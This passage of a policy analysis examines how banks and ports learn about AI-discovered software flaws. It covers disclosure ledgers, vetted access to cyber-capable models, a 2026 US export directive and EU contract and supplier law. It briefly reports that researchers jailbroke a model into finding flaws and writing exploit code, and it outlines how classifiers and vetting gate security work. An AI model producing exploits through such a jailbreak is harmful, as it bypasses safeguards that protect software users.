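A mid-sized bank or port operator with no special arrangement with an AI developer will rarely get direct notice before a powerful model comes out, but a staged release gives it an indirect warning. OpenAI, for example, gave GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners on 26 June and said general release would follow within weeks. That was enough time to postpone staff holidays or bring forward a patch, but not to replace an old payment system. An open-weight model may appear with less warning, and its developer can't withdraw it afterwards.

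The two firms also can't learn which undisclosed flaws are in the software they run. In April Anthropic said over 99% of the vulnerabilities it had found were still unpatched. By 22 May developers had patched 97 of the 1,596 flaws Anthropic had reported in open-source software, which left 94% unpatched. By 2 November they had patched 629 of 5,087, which left about 88%. The unpatched share fell between May and November, but the number of reported flaws without a known patch nearly tripled, from 1,499 to 4,458.

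The November share leaves out flaws that Anthropic hasn't reported yet. Outside firms had confirmed 6,009 findings, but only 1,862 of those had gone to developers. Some of the other 4,147 are duplicates or flaws that nobody is likely to fix, but Anthropic acknowledges that many real flaws are waiting to be reported because it and its partners lack the capacity. Among all the confirmed findings and those that Anthropic sent directly without an outside check, about 93% remain unpatched. This figure is more comparable with April's, though the comparison is still rough.

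Anthropic publishes a ledger with an entry for each finding it has reported or plans to report, but the entries are of little use for patching. Before Anthropic tells the developer about a flaw, the entry shows a date and a hash, a long code computed from the details of the finding that nobody can use to work out what the flaw is. Once Anthropic has told the developer, the entry also shows how severe the flaw is, but the name of the software stays hidden until the disclosure period ends. A bank can therefore see that someone has confirmed a high-severity flaw without knowing whether it uses the affected software. Anyone can later use the hash to check that Anthropic hasn't changed the details.

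The figures can also be out of date. In *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026), a VulnCheck researcher noted that the ledger was not updated between 22 May and late summer. Anthropic has since updated its dashboard roughly once a month. In November, three of the totals fell because Anthropic had found that many reported flaws duplicated its other findings. Anthropic was right to correct the count, but changes between updates may therefore reflect better bookkeeping as well as progress on repairs.

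After a flaw is published, each firm still has to work out whether it affects its own systems, a difficulty described in eWeek's *Anthropic Mythos Finds 23,019 Vulnerability Candidates as Patching Lags* (2026). The bank can make this easier by keeping an inventory of its software and asking suppliers for SBOMs. The port will have more trouble, because the makers of its older equipment may have no list of components to provide. Benchmarks can't replace this information, because a model's score on a simulated network doesn't show whether an intruder could get from the port's office computers to its cranes.

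AI developers hold most of the evidence about misuse. If a developer bans someone for planning an attack on a payment system, the bank that uses the system may never hear about it. SC Media reports that Anthropic has promised US officials advance access to threat intelligence, but that doesn't guarantee that a bank or port will receive a warning in time. Developers have good reasons for some of this secrecy, such as protecting their users' privacy and not revealing to attackers how they were caught, but they can still tell a likely victim which of its systems someone has been studying.

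### Should firms learn about flaws earlier?

The main argument for secrecy is that attackers read disclosures too. If Anthropic published all its unpatched findings, criminals would have thousands of possible targets before defenders had patches to install. Many users also need time to install a patch after it comes out, so Anthropic delays publishing the full technical details. It currently waits about 45 days after a patch, but a new policy, Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities*, generally cuts the wait to 30 days for flaws that the company reports from 1 January 2027.

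Secrecy also makes developers' claims hard to check. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, Schneier objects that Anthropic expects the public to trust it while it withholds the details. The ledger partly addresses this objection, because outsiders can check each finding once it becomes public. But thousands are still secret, so outsiders can't check the findings a bank most needs to know about.

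Keeping a flaw secret also becomes harder to justify as more people get models that can find it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that there is a 1% chance each month that some attacker will independently find a particular flaw. Over 90 days of secrecy, the chance is about 3%. If better models raise the monthly chance to 10%, the chance over 90 days rises to about 27%, compared with 10% over 30 days. A shorter deadline then makes sense if it leads developers to produce patches sooner.

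Under its new policy, Anthropic aims to disclose critical and high-severity flaws 30 days after reporting them and others after 45 days, or when a patch comes out if that is sooner. The current limit is 90 days. If attackers are already using a flaw, Anthropic will aim to disclose it after seven days. It may give a developer who is making progress on an ordinary flaw 14 more days, and it can change the dates for other reasons.

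Under the new deadlines, a critical flaw that Anthropic reports on 1 January could become public on 31 January without a patch. By November, open-source developers had patched only about an eighth of the flaws Anthropic had reported, so this could happen often unless they speed up or Anthropic grants many extensions. Banks and ports should prepare to isolate a product or switch off one of its features while they wait for a patch. This is especially important for the port, which may be unable to install a patch for months even when one exists.

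Embargoed sharing is a middle course, in which a trusted group learns about a flaw before the public does and agrees to keep it secret. Software makers already do this when several of them have to fix the same component. If operators were included, a bank could move a vulnerable service behind another layer of protection, or a port could disconnect a controller, before attackers learned about the flaw.

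The danger is that somebody will leak the information or an intruder will steal it. If each recipient has a 0.1% chance of leaking a warning, again an invented figure, the chance of at least one leak is about 1% among ten recipients and 63% among a thousand. Moussouris has the same concern about Gold Eagle, because an intruder who broke into a central store of unpatched flaws could steal them all at once. Small groups are safer, but they tend to consist of large banks and technology companies, so the mid-sized bank and the port would again be among the last to receive warnings.

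A warning can leave out the technical details and give only an instruction, such as to isolate a certain product by Friday. This is safer than sharing the full report, but less safe than it used to be, because an attacker with a capable model can search the named product for the flaw. The best time for such a warning is therefore probably a few days before the patch comes out. A bank could then have staff ready to install the patch, and a port could arrange a shutdown or put a barrier around the equipment. An attacker who saw the warning would have only those few days to find the flaw and build an exploit.

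## Who can use the strongest models for defence?

A bank that can run a Mythos-class model on its own systems can look for flaws itself instead of waiting for someone else to warn it. AI developers largely decide which banks can do this. The public versions of their strongest models block most security work, so a firm that wants to test an exploit or simulate a break-in has to apply for gated access. In April Anthropic admitted about 50 organisations. In June a US government order cut off even approved users overnight. By December any of Anthropic's business customers could apply.

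### How vetting works

Anthropic's public models rely on classifiers, smaller AI systems that check each conversation and block potentially harmful cyber requests. A bank's tester and a criminal may type the same request, so a classifier often can't tell them apart. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company deliberately blocks many requests that are probably harmless, to leave attackers fewer gaps. In August, Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported that many cyber defenders were getting frequent refusals from frontier models.

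When a developer vets users, it knows who is asking and can relax the classifiers for them. Anthropic used to vet users through two schemes, Project Glasswing for Mythos and a verification programme for its other models. On 6 October it merged them into one programme with three tiers, all of which include Mythos (*Expanding the Cyber Verification Program*, 2026). OpenAI has had two tiers since August in its Daybreak programme. UC Today's *OpenAI Expands Daybreak With GPT-5.6-Cyber as Autonomous Threats Grow* describes what each tier allows.

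| Tier | Who can get it | Typical work |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: Defense Access | Organisations and individuals | Monitoring, incident response, malware analysis |
| Anthropic: Red Team Access | Organisations only | Penetration testing and other simulated attacks |
| Anthropic: Specialized Access | Organisations, including existing Glasswing members | Work that needs the fewest restrictions |
| OpenAI: Daybreak Blue | Most business security teams | Finding flaws, reviewing code, incident response, checking patches |
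| OpenAI: Daybreak Red | "Trusted customer partners" | Penetration testing, confirming exploits, vulnerability research |

Anthropic's higher tiers have fewer blocks but stricter identity checks and security requirements, according to *Anthropic, Cyber Verification Program 3단계 개편* (2026), a summary on a Korean developers' forum. Defense Access users have until 15 December to adopt log-ins that resist phishing and to stop using API keys, which are codes that programs use to log in. These changes make sense because a thief who took over a vetted account, through phishing or a stolen key, would also get its relaxed safeguards.

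Users also have to let Anthropic keep their data, for 30 days by default. This is awkward for a bank, whose conversations with the model may include its source code and details of flaws it hasn't fixed. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* describes a planned alternative, where automated monitoring runs on data stored in the customer's own systems. Until that is ready, eligible customers that already have an agreement that Anthropic will keep none of their data can use Mythos 5.2 on the same terms.

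OpenAI offered broader access from the start. It launched Trusted Access for Cyber on 5 February, two months before Glasswing, and relied on identity checks instead of a short list of partners. It wanted to reach legitimate users "of all sizes", according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI expands its cyber defense program with GPT-5.4-Cyber for vetted researchers*. In May it gave selected organisations that protect critical infrastructure a preview of GPT-5.5-Cyber. Crisanto and colleagues note that OpenAI trained this version mainly to refuse less, and did not intend it to be much more capable than the public GPT-5.5. OpenAI forbids even trusted users to steal data, create malware or test systems without authorisation. GPT-5.6-Cyber followed in August, and Anthropic's November comparison of models includes a GPT-6 Cyber.

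A firm can also get the results of a gated model without using the model directly. Since 21 August, customers on Anthropic's Enterprise plan have been able to run Mythos on code they own through a product called Claude Security. According to Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026), they receive a list of flaws and suggested fixes, but can't tell Mythos to write an exploit. Anthropic is also working with security vendors to build Mythos into their products on the same basis. Indirect access is probably the easiest option for a small bank, though the bank can't use Mythos to check whether an intruder could exploit a flaw on its network.

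The price has also fallen by about two-thirds. Mythos Preview cost $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens once a member had used up its free credits. Mythos 5.2 costs $8 and $40.

### Which operators are known to have access

Anthropic named its launch partners in April but declined to name the approximately 150 organisations it added in June, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Offers Mythos Model Access to 150 Additional Groups* (2026). Press reports and members have identified a few. Crisanto and colleagues cite a Financial Times report that names the New York Stock Exchange and Swift, the network through which banks send each other payment messages. Kutler and Weldon report that Broadridge, which supplies technology to much of the financial sector, joined in June.

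| Sector | Organisations publicly linked to Mythos access |
|---|---|
| Banks | JPMorganChase, Bank of America, Citigroup, Goldman Sachs, Morgan Stanley, Bank of New York Mellon |
| Market infrastructure and suppliers | New York Stock Exchange, Swift, Broadridge |
| Energy and water | No named operators, though both sectors joined in June; the OT security firms Dragos and Nozomi Networks |
| Transport | No named operators |
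| Public bodies | NATO and the EU's cyber security agency, ENISA |

All six banks are American. Other banks may well have access, since a firm has little reason to tell attackers which tools it uses. An airport can't learn from a public list whether its baggage supplier has searched its own code with Mythos, so it has to ask the supplier.

Anthropic chose the June members partly by how many people depend on their code. It estimated that a major attack on most of them could affect more than 100 million people. Many were software suppliers, whose fixes reach all their customers. This is a sensible way to choose, but it almost guarantees that a regional bank or a small port will get access late.

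In October Anthropic started a separate programme for the operational technology (OT) that runs power grids, water systems and transport networks. It says it will provide on-site engineers and threat research as well as models (Anthropic, 2026). The engineers may be more valuable than the models, because few operators have staff who understand both AI and industrial controllers.

### The export directive of June 2026

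Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. Three days later, the US government ordered it to cut off access for all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. The company couldn't check users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone. Its other models were unaffected, so in principle Glasswing members could still use the older Mythos Preview.

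The government had learned of a jailbreak, a way of getting round a model's safeguards. Researchers at Amazon, a Glasswing partner, had prompted Fable 5 into identifying several software flaws. In one case the model also wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw. The order contained no details of the security concern.

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) objected the same day. The company accepted that a government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wanted a transparent legal process based on technical facts. It argued that withdrawing a model over one narrow jailbreak would stop nearly all new releases if the same standard applied to everyone. Anthropic later tested older and weaker models. Several found the same flaws, and all of them reproduced the exploit code. If these results hold, the order removed little that an attacker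 couldn't get elsewhere. But Anthropic ran the tests itself, and the government hasn't published its reasoning in similar detail.

The two sides spent the next two weeks working on a fix. Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the Amazon technique more than 99% of the time but interrupts ordinary coding more often. Researchers at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the old and new safeguards and, according to Anthropic, agreed that both were extremely strong. On 26 June the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, let about 100 vetted US organisations, including banks and infrastructure providers, use Mythos 5 again. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and access to Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. Fortune (2026) reports that Lutnick described the work as ensuring Fable's "alignment" with US interests.

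The ESRB's July report describes Glasswing as effectively halted. That stopped being true when the controls ended, though foreign members did not immediately regain everything they had lost. On 30 June, Anthropic was still negotiating with the government over its international partners' access to Mythos 5. According to the Korean summary, the next version, Mythos 5.1, was open only to certain US organisations until the October changes.

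The order also created a problem for American banks, because many of their security staff are foreign nationals. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advises companies to consider whether they need internal controls based on their AI users' nationality. Without such controls, a New York bank with engineers in India might have to either break a similar order or switch the model off for everyone, as Anthropic did.

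### Sovereign access risk

Australian organisations were among those that gained access to Mythos at the start of June. Within two weeks the directive had cut them off from the newest models. On 24 June the regulator APRA described the danger as "sovereign access risk", meaning that a foreign government can cut off an AI model that a firm depends on. APRA told boards to treat a frontier model like any other critical supplier and to ask who controls access, what happens if the model is withdrawn and what the firm would use instead.

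How serious the risk is depends on how a bank uses the model. A bank that scans its code every month could have delayed its scan during June's 19-day interruption, but one that relied on the model to investigate intrusions could have been unable to investigate an attack. The second bank needs a replacement it has already tested, because it won't have time to learn a new tool while an intruder is in its network.

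A second supplier helps only if the same government can't block both. Anthropic and OpenAI are both American, and OpenAI told the US government which partners would receive its limited preview of GPT-5.6. An open-weight model running on the bank's own computers would remain available whatever the US government decided. The best open-weight models are Chinese and less capable than Anthropic's and OpenAI's, but they may be good enough as a fallback.

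The ESRB fears that access to AI models could become a means of political pressure, and that European firms can't count on early access to future models. It points out that only one of the leading AI providers used by Europe's financial sector, the French company Mistral, has its headquarters in the EU. At first neither Anthropic nor OpenAI offered its restricted cyber models to European institutions, and the later expansions did not reach every member state. Crisanto and colleagues' partial list of countries that joined Glasswing in June includes seven from the EU.

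The June directive makes this fear reasonable, even though the interruption was short and didn't single out Europe. A European bank could do everything its supervisor asked and still lose its best tool because of a dispute between a US company and the US government. The European Commission plans to set up its own capacity to evaluate AI models in 2027 and to work with ENISA on a secure platform for testing AI for cyber security. But testing models is much easier than building competing ones, so these plans would improve Europe's knowledge of the models more than they would reduce its dependence on them.

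### What small banks are worried about

Michelle Bowman of the Federal Reserve said in May that banks of all sizes had expressed concern about access to Mythos. At the end of that month, Andrew Bailey said British banks had not yet worked out how to get it. APRA expected Australia's largest institutions to gain access early and asked, "But what about everyone else?" It urged early users to share what they learn and noted that some of Australia's biggest financial institutions had already offered technical help to smaller companies.

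Contracts initially made it harder for members to share their findings. In May Representative Josh Gottheimer argued in a letter to Anthropic's chief executive that no contract should stop a member from warning others about an urgent cyber risk. Quartz (2026) reports that the company changed its terms around then to let members share important findings outside the programme. A small bank may therefore benefit from a large bank's access, but only if the large bank chooses to share what it finds.

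The developers' power to choose who gets access also affects competition. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) argues that access to models now gives security vendors an advantage in a business that used to depend on talent, data and infrastructure. Anthropic sells its own security product, so it has a commercial interest in who else gets Mythos. Published admission criteria and a way to appeal a refusal would help show that this interest doesn't influence its choices.

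Access has improved for small firms since spring. Individual researchers can now apply for Defense Access, and Claude Security lets Enterprise customers use Mythos scans without direct access to the model. But Anthropic estimated in June that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and software maintainers would probably need the most advanced tools. At the time, about 200 organisations had access to Mythos.

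### Is restricting access worth it?

Developers restrict these models to give defenders a head start, since immediate public release would give criminals access at the same time as the people who maintain the software. If Microsoft repairs Windows before attackers have a similar model, every port that installs the update benefits, even if its operators have never heard of Glasswing. Fixes to open-source libraries protect the payment systems and industrial controllers that use them in the same way.

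Repairs to shared software do not fix code that only one firm uses. A bank may have written its own payment software decades ago, and an airport may have paid a contractor to connect its check-in and baggage systems. Microsoft will not look for flaws in these. This was a strong objection to restricting access in spring, because most firms could not run Mythos on their own code. The objection has been weaker since August, although Claude Security requires the customer to own the code, and many operators own very little of the code they run.

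The head start is also temporary. In June Anthropic expected many other companies to have Mythos-class models within 6 to 12 months, possibly without safeguards. AISI's estimate of how far open-weight models lag behind the strongest models implied an even earlier date. OpenAI released the comparable GPT-5.5 to the public within weeks, but its default filters blocked exploit work. Competition between developers therefore matters less to the head start than the arrival of a strong model whose safeguards anyone can remove.

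The value of the delay depends on what defenders did with it. Glasswing has helped to find more than 100,000 flaws, according to Reuters' *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams* (2026). Yet most of the flaws that Anthropic has reported to open-source developers were still unpatched in November, so defenders of that software have spent much of their head start finding flaws rather than fixing them. Anthropic conceded in October that it had not yet reduced cyber risk enough. Restricting the model in April was still the better choice, because immediate release would have left defenders with the same backlog and more attackers able to exploit it. But keeping a competent bank out for longer also has a downside, which grows as attackers find other models.

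### Access without the staff to use it

Allison Sagraves, former chief data officer of M&T Bank, told Kutler and Weldon that most institutions have built nothing to handle the thousands of findings a model can produce, and have no one clearly responsible for how quickly each is fixed. CyberScoop reports that three security organisations, the Cloud Security Alliance, the SANS Institute and OWASP, jointly warned that firms were "likely to be overwhelmed" by attackers using AI.

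Suppose a small bank's two engineers can fix five flaws a week. If they scan all the bank's software and find 200 genuine flaws, the repairs will take 40 weeks. If they scan only the customer log-in and payment code and find 20, they can fix those in four weeks and then scan the next system. The smaller scan is also safer. Four weeks after a full scan, the bank would still have a list of 180 unrepaired flaws, which would be very useful to an intruder who stole it.

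The models can do some of the repair work. Many Glasswing members use Mythos to write patches, and firms used Claude Security to patch more than 2,100 flaws in its first three weeks. That was in spring, when Claude Security still ran on the publicly available Opus 4.8, so firms could do useful work without a gated model. A person must still approve every patch in Claude Security, and a bank must also test each patch against its other systems. If a firm is short of engineers, faster patch-writing helps only until this testing becomes the bottleneck.

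APRA told firms not to wait for the newest technology or mistake access to it for resilience. This is good advice for a small bank that has yet to install last month's patches. Mythos would find more flaws for it to fix, when attackers already know about the most urgent ones it has yet to fix. A larger bank with a team that can fix what the model finds has more to gain, especially if it writes much of its own software. A port that buys nearly everything from manufacturers would usually do better to press them to apply for access, because they have the source code and can change it.

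## What can firms already demand under contracts and law?

A port can press its crane manufacturer to search its own code with Mythos, but no law obliges the manufacturer to agree. A bank in the EU, by contrast, can insist on audits and on help during an attack, because EU law requires those terms in its contracts with software suppliers. The same terms apply to an AI developer whose service the bank buys. The bank can demand nothing from a developer whose model only attackers use, because the law on supplier risk covers only suppliers.

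The table shows the main laws as they stood in early December 2026.

| Law | Who must comply | Dates | Who enforces it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digital Operational Resilience Act, DORA (EU) | Financial firms; suppliers designated as critical | Since 17 January 2025 | Financial supervisors |
| Critical third parties regime (UK) | Suppliers that the Treasury designates | First four since 13 July 2026 | Bank of England, Prudential Regulation Authority, FCA |
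| Bank Service Company Act (US) | Companies that perform services for banks | Since 1962 | Federal banking regulators |
| Cyber Resilience Act (EU) | Makers of software and connected devices | Reporting since 11 September 2026; most other duties from 11 December 2027 | National market surveillance authorities |
| NIS2 directive (EU) | Larger operators in energy, transport, water and other sectors | National laws due by 17 October 2024 | National authorities |
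| AI Act, rules on general-purpose models (EU) | AI developers | Duties since 2 August 2025; enforcement since 2 August 2026 | European Commission |

If a supplier breaks one of these laws, a bank or port can usually only complain to the authority listed in the last column. The rights it can enforce itself come mainly from its contracts.

### What a bank's contracts must contain

The European Union's DORA, *Regulation (EU) 2022/2554* (2022), lists terms that financial firms must put in their contracts for technology services. Every contract must describe the service, state where the supplier will process data, oblige the supplier to help when an incident affects the service, and give the firm a right to terminate. The terms are stricter for a service that supports a critical or important function, as a payment package normally does. These stricter terms apply even if regulators have not designated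 the supplier as critical.

For these important services, the bank must have "unrestricted rights of access, inspection and audit", as reproduced in Advisera's *Article 30*. The bank, its supervisor or an outside auditor can use these rights and copy relevant documents on site. The supplier can't override these rights elsewhere in the contract. A more detailed standard, reproduced in Springlex's *Article 8 Contractual clauses*, adds a right to test the supplier's technology.

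An auditor could check how long the vendor took to release its last 20 critical patches, or whether it keeps a list of the components in its product. This gives the bank real assurance because someone other than the vendor examines the evidence. But an audit can't show that the code has no undiscovered flaws. DORA also sets no deadline for patches, so the bank has to negotiate one.

DORA also requires EU financial firms to keep a register of their technology suppliers, as Linklaters' *EU finalises DORA register rules* (2024) explains. The register lists contracts, so it won't include the volunteers who wrote a software library inside a product.

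DORA also requires firms chosen by their supervisors to undergo threat-led penetration testing, generally at least every three years. The testers study who is likely to attack the firm, then imitate those attackers on its live systems. Suppliers that support important functions must agree to take part. The test gives a bank good evidence of how its defences and its suppliers' would work together.

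The results may not stay valid for long, though. Linklaters points out that each new generation of models may leave the previous round of defensive testing incomplete. AISI estimated in February that the length of task models can handle was doubling every 4.7 months. If that rate continued, it would grow about 200-fold between two tests three years apart. The testers also need a strong model, because without one they might fail to get into a bank that better-equipped criminals could enter.

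In September, new guidelines from the European Banking Authority changed the rules on contracts for services other than technology, according to Morrison Foerster's *EBA Publishes Updated Guidelines on Third-Party Risk Management* (2026). The rules on software contracts did not change.

### Flaw reports, patches and lists of components

Since 11 September 2026, the European Union's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024) has required companies that make software and connected devices to report any vulnerability in their products that they know attackers are using. They must send an early warning within 24 hours of finding out, fuller details within 72 hours, and a final report within 14 days of a fix or workaround becoming available. These reports go to a national cyber response team and to the EU's cyber security agency, ENISA.

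The manufacturer must also tell affected users and explain how to protect themselves, but the act sets no deadline in hours for this. If the manufacturer is too slow, the response team may warn users itself. Response teams can also delay passing reports to their counterparts in other countries. cyberresilienceact.eu's *A Newly Adopted Delegated Act Lets Authorities Hit Pause on Vulnerability Disclosure* (2026) describes the resulting store of unpatched flaws as an extraordinary target for attackers. Katie Moussouris has the same worry about Gold Eagle.

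These duties will cover few of the flaws that AI finds, because a manufacturer has to report a flaw only when attackers are using it. VulnCheck knew of two exploited flaws among the 442 CVEs that credit Anthropic. If that count is complete, manufacturers would not have had to report the other 440.

From 11 December 2027 manufacturers will also have to fix flaws and provide security updates for at least five years, or for the product's expected life if that is shorter. They will have to check the open-source components they use, and when they find a flaw in one, they must tell its maintainer and share any fix they have written. These reports and fixes could help volunteer maintainers a great deal, because a vendor can currently repair its own copy of a library without telling anyone.

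The act will also require each manufacturer to draw up an SBOM. Market surveillance authorities can ask for the SBOM, but the act does not give customers a right to see it. The SBOM has to cover only the top level of components. If a payment package uses a networking toolkit that contains wolfSSL, the SBOM might name only the toolkit. A bank should therefore ask in its contract for a complete list with every new version. The act lets buyers set stricter requirements than its own.

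### What ports, airports and power companies can demand

NIS2 requires larger transport and energy operators to manage cyber risk, including the risk from their suppliers. An operator has to consider the weaknesses of each direct supplier and how securely that supplier develops its products. Unlike DORA, NIS2 doesn't list terms that every contract must include. A port that wants the right to audit its crane manufacturer has to negotiate for it and can't cite a legal requirement. If the manufacturer refuses, the port still answers to the regulator for the risk.

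The Cyber Resilience Act allows national governments to require operators covered by NIS2 to use products that meet stricter standards. A manufacturer would find a rule that applied to every port in the country harder to ignore than a letter from one port.

Old equipment is the largest gap. The reporting duties cover products already on the market, according to SAFECode, an industry group for secure software development. Most of the other duties apply only to products sold from 11 December 2027, or to older ones substantially changed after that date. Addleshaw Goddard's *CRA reporting obligations* (2026) adds that a manufacturer must keep reporting exploited flaws after it stops supporting a product, but no longer has to repair them. The maker of a crane controller sold in 2015 would therefore have to report that attackers were using a flaw in it, but could lawfully leave the flaw unpatched.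 The act also excludes certified aviation equipment and marine equipment, which have their own safety rules.

### Buying from an AI developer

When a bank buys an AI service for an important function, DORA's contract terms apply as they do to any other technology. The bank can ask for notice of incidents, audit rights and a plan for moving to another provider. The AI Act also requires model developers to tell companies that build products on their models what those models can and can't do.

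Many banks use AI models through another company, such as a cloud provider, and have no direct contract with the developer. Business Quarter's *European regulators consider direct AI supervision* (2026) notes that these banks must still consider their dependence on the developer. In practice, they have to pass their demands through each supplier in the chain, and may get less information at each step.

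A contract also offers little protection against an order like the US export directive in June, because suppliers commonly exclude liability when a government forces them to stop a service. Even if the bank were entitled to a refund, it would still have no model, so the exit plan that DORA requires is more useful to it than a claim for damages.

Supervisors have their own powers over the most important suppliers. ESMA's *The European Supervisory Authorities designate critical ICT third-party providers* (2025) explains that the three European financial authorities used firms' registers to identify candidates, then designated 19 companies as critical in November 2025. The list includes Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud and Microsoft, but neither Anthropic nor OpenAI. In the UK, the Treasury has designated Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud, Microsoft and Oracle, according to the FCA's *UK financial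 regulators to begin overseeing Critical Third Parties announced by Treasury* (2026).

Neither the EU nor the UK appears to have designated a specialist AI developer by early December. Google and Microsoft also develop AI models, but the UK named their cloud and technology subsidiaries because so many financial firms rely on their services.

This may change. At a conference in Paris on 2 December, EU officials said specialist AI developers would probably meet the criteria in future. The criteria include how important the supplier is to the financial system, whether firms use it for essential work and how easily they could replace it. Marc Andries, who helps lead DORA oversight, said AI companies had shown interest in joining the framework. Business Quarter reports that officials have set no timetable. The UK could move faster, since HM Treasury (2024) expects to decide on each recommendation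 from the regulators in about six months. If the regulators recommended an AI developer now, the decision would come around June 2027.

If a developer were designated under DORA, a lead supervisor could demand information, inspect the developer and recommend changes. The supervisor could fine the developer for refusing to cooperate with an inspection, but not for rejecting a recommendation. As a last resort, national supervisors could order banks to stop using the service, which would also harm the banks. *Risk managers question US reach of Dora third-party list* (Clancy and Pielichata, 2026) reports doubts about how much control EU regulators would have over American suppliers, even with some of their European subsidiaries on the list.

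A bank would also keep its own responsibilities if its supplier were designated. Lewis Silkin's *UK designates first technology providers under the Critical Third Parties regime* (2026) warns firms that designation is no substitute for testing how they would cope if a supplier failed.

In the US, the Bank Service Company Act lets supervisors examine companies that perform services such as data processing for a bank, as if the bank did the work itself. Supervisors do not have to designate the supplier first. Client banks can ask their supervisor for the examination report, which is useful to a small bank that could not carry out such an inspection itself. The examination covers only the work that the supplier does for banks.

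### How bargaining power limits these rights

DORA requires banks to obtain certain contract terms but does not require ordinary suppliers to offer them. A large bank can threaten to switch suppliers, but a small one may have to accept the supplier's standard terms or do without a product it needs to process payments.

The law still improves the small bank's position, because every financial firm in the EU has to ask for the same terms. A supplier that refused them would risk losing the whole market, so the largest cloud companies now offer standard contract additions for DORA. Ports and power companies have no common list of terms, and each has to bargain largely on its own. They would gain from agreeing on one through their trade associations, as Europe's airports began to do in their May letter.

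A right to audit a supplier can be harder to use than to obtain. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 400 banks each send auditors to the same supplier for two days a year. The supplier would host 800 days of audits a year, or more than three audits at once on an average working day. Some visits might also expose other customers' data. DORA lets the parties agree on "alternative assurance levels" in such cases (Springlex, 2022). Banks can also share an audit or rely partly on a certificate from an outside assessor.

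A shared audit is the best option for most small banks because they can split the cost of specialists that none could afford alone. A certificate is cheaper but reveals less. It may show that the supplier had a sound patching process last March, but not whether it has patched the flaw that matters today.

The right to terminate is weak as well. If replacing a payment package takes 18 months, the vendor knows that the bank won't leave over a patch that is 30 days late. Damages may not worry the vendor much either. If the contract caps its liability at one year's fees of €200,000, the vendor would pay only 2% of a €10 million loss. A bank has the most influence before it signs or renews, so it should negotiate then for a patching deadline with an automatic price reduction for each day of delay. That is easier to enforce than a general promise of good security, because the bank doesn't have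 to prove what the delay cost.

### A payment package with a flawed library

Suppose a bank in Frankfurt runs a payment package from a mid-sized vendor. The package contains an open-source library that unpaid volunteers maintain. In December 2026 an AI developer's model finds a critical flaw in the library, and the developer reports it privately to the volunteers. They publish a fix on day 20. The vendor takes another 15 days to build the fix into its package and test it, and the bank installs the new version in three days. The bank is therefore exposed to a publicly known flaw for 18 days.

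During the first 20 days, the bank has no right to know that the flaw exists. Since the library's code is public, the bank could search it with its own model and might find the flaw. The bank may not be able to search the rest of the package, because the vendor keeps that code secret and the licence may forbid customers from reverse-engineering the program.

Once the repair is public, the vendor is the only one of the three that owes the bank anything. If the contract gave the vendor five days to pass on a critical repair, the bank's exposure would fall from 18 days to eight. The bank could also ask for a temporary workaround, such as switching off the feature that uses the library. If an attacker got in through the flaw, the vendor would have to help with the incident. The bank could later audit the vendor to find out why the patch took 15 days.

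All of this depends on the bank knowing that the library is in the package. An SBOM would let it start asking questions on day 20, whereas it might otherwise first hear of the flaw when the new version arrived on day 35.

In December 2026 the Cyber Resilience Act does not yet require the vendor to repair the flaw. If the vendor learns that attackers are exploiting the flaw in its product, it must notify the authorities and warn affected customers. From December 2027 the vendor will also have to repair flaws promptly in the products the act covers, but the bank will still want its contract to set a repair deadline in days.

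The volunteers owe the bank nothing, because open-source licences normally offer the software without any warranty and the Cyber Resilience Act exempts people who do not make money from their code. This is fair, since they never agreed to protect a bank, and many of them might stop publishing if they had a legal duty to do so. The bank can still speed up the repair by sending them a fix, lending them an engineer or paying for support. It should also check who maintains each library. For example, a company sells commercial licences for wolfSSL, so a customer can buy support and the act may treat the company as a manufacturer.

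The AI developer doesn't have to warn the bank either, even if the bank buys its models. The Cyber Resilience Act lets anyone report a flaw to a response team or ENISA, but doesn't require someone who finds a flaw in another company's product to do so. Anthropic's disclosure policy describes what the company intends to do, and the company can change it. A large bank might try to negotiate early warnings in its contract, but the developer would have good reason to refuse, because the warnings would give one customer secret information about software that thousands of others use.

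### A model that only attackers use

If attackers found the library's flaw on day 10 with a model from a different company, one the bank has never dealt with, DORA wouldn't help, because that company supplies the bank with nothing. The company wouldn't appear in the bank's register, and the bank would have no contract letting it audit the model's safeguards. The UK regime and the US Bank Service Company Act also depend on services to financial firms. NIS2 wouldn't help a port in the same position, because it regulates the port's suppliers only through the port's purchases.

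Designating the company as critical would change little for this bank. DORA oversight focuses on whether a supplier's services to financial firms are safe and reliable. A developer could satisfy its overseer even while criminals used another version of its model to attack the same firms.

The AI Act comes closest of the laws in the table to covering the attackers' model. It applies to models on the EU market, whoever their customers are. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models must test them, including with adversarial tests, and must assess and reduce systemic risks. They must also protect the models from theft and report serious incidents. Developers can show that they comply by following a voluntary code of practice, which lists help with cyber attacks among the risks to assess. The delay reported in *EU banks welcome high-risk systems breather from delay in AI act* (Clancy,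 2026) concerned a different part of the act, the rules for high-risk AI systems.

Since August the Commission has been able to demand documents, evaluate a model itself and fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. These powers belong to the Commission, but a bank that has built its own product on a developer's model can make a formal complaint about that developer. A port that has never bought AI has no such right, though it can write to the Commission like anyone else. Developers report serious incidents to the authorities, but the act does not require them to tell the victim, so it would not by itself prevent another slow warning like the one in the Australian Medicare case.

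The act is also much weaker once attackers have downloaded an open-weight model. The Commission can fine the developer and restrict further distribution in the EU, but it can't recall the copies. The ESRB concluded in July that no fully effective framework existed for reducing the risk from open-weight models. It thought such a framework would require AI developers, software companies, open-source maintainers, financial firms and authorities to work together.

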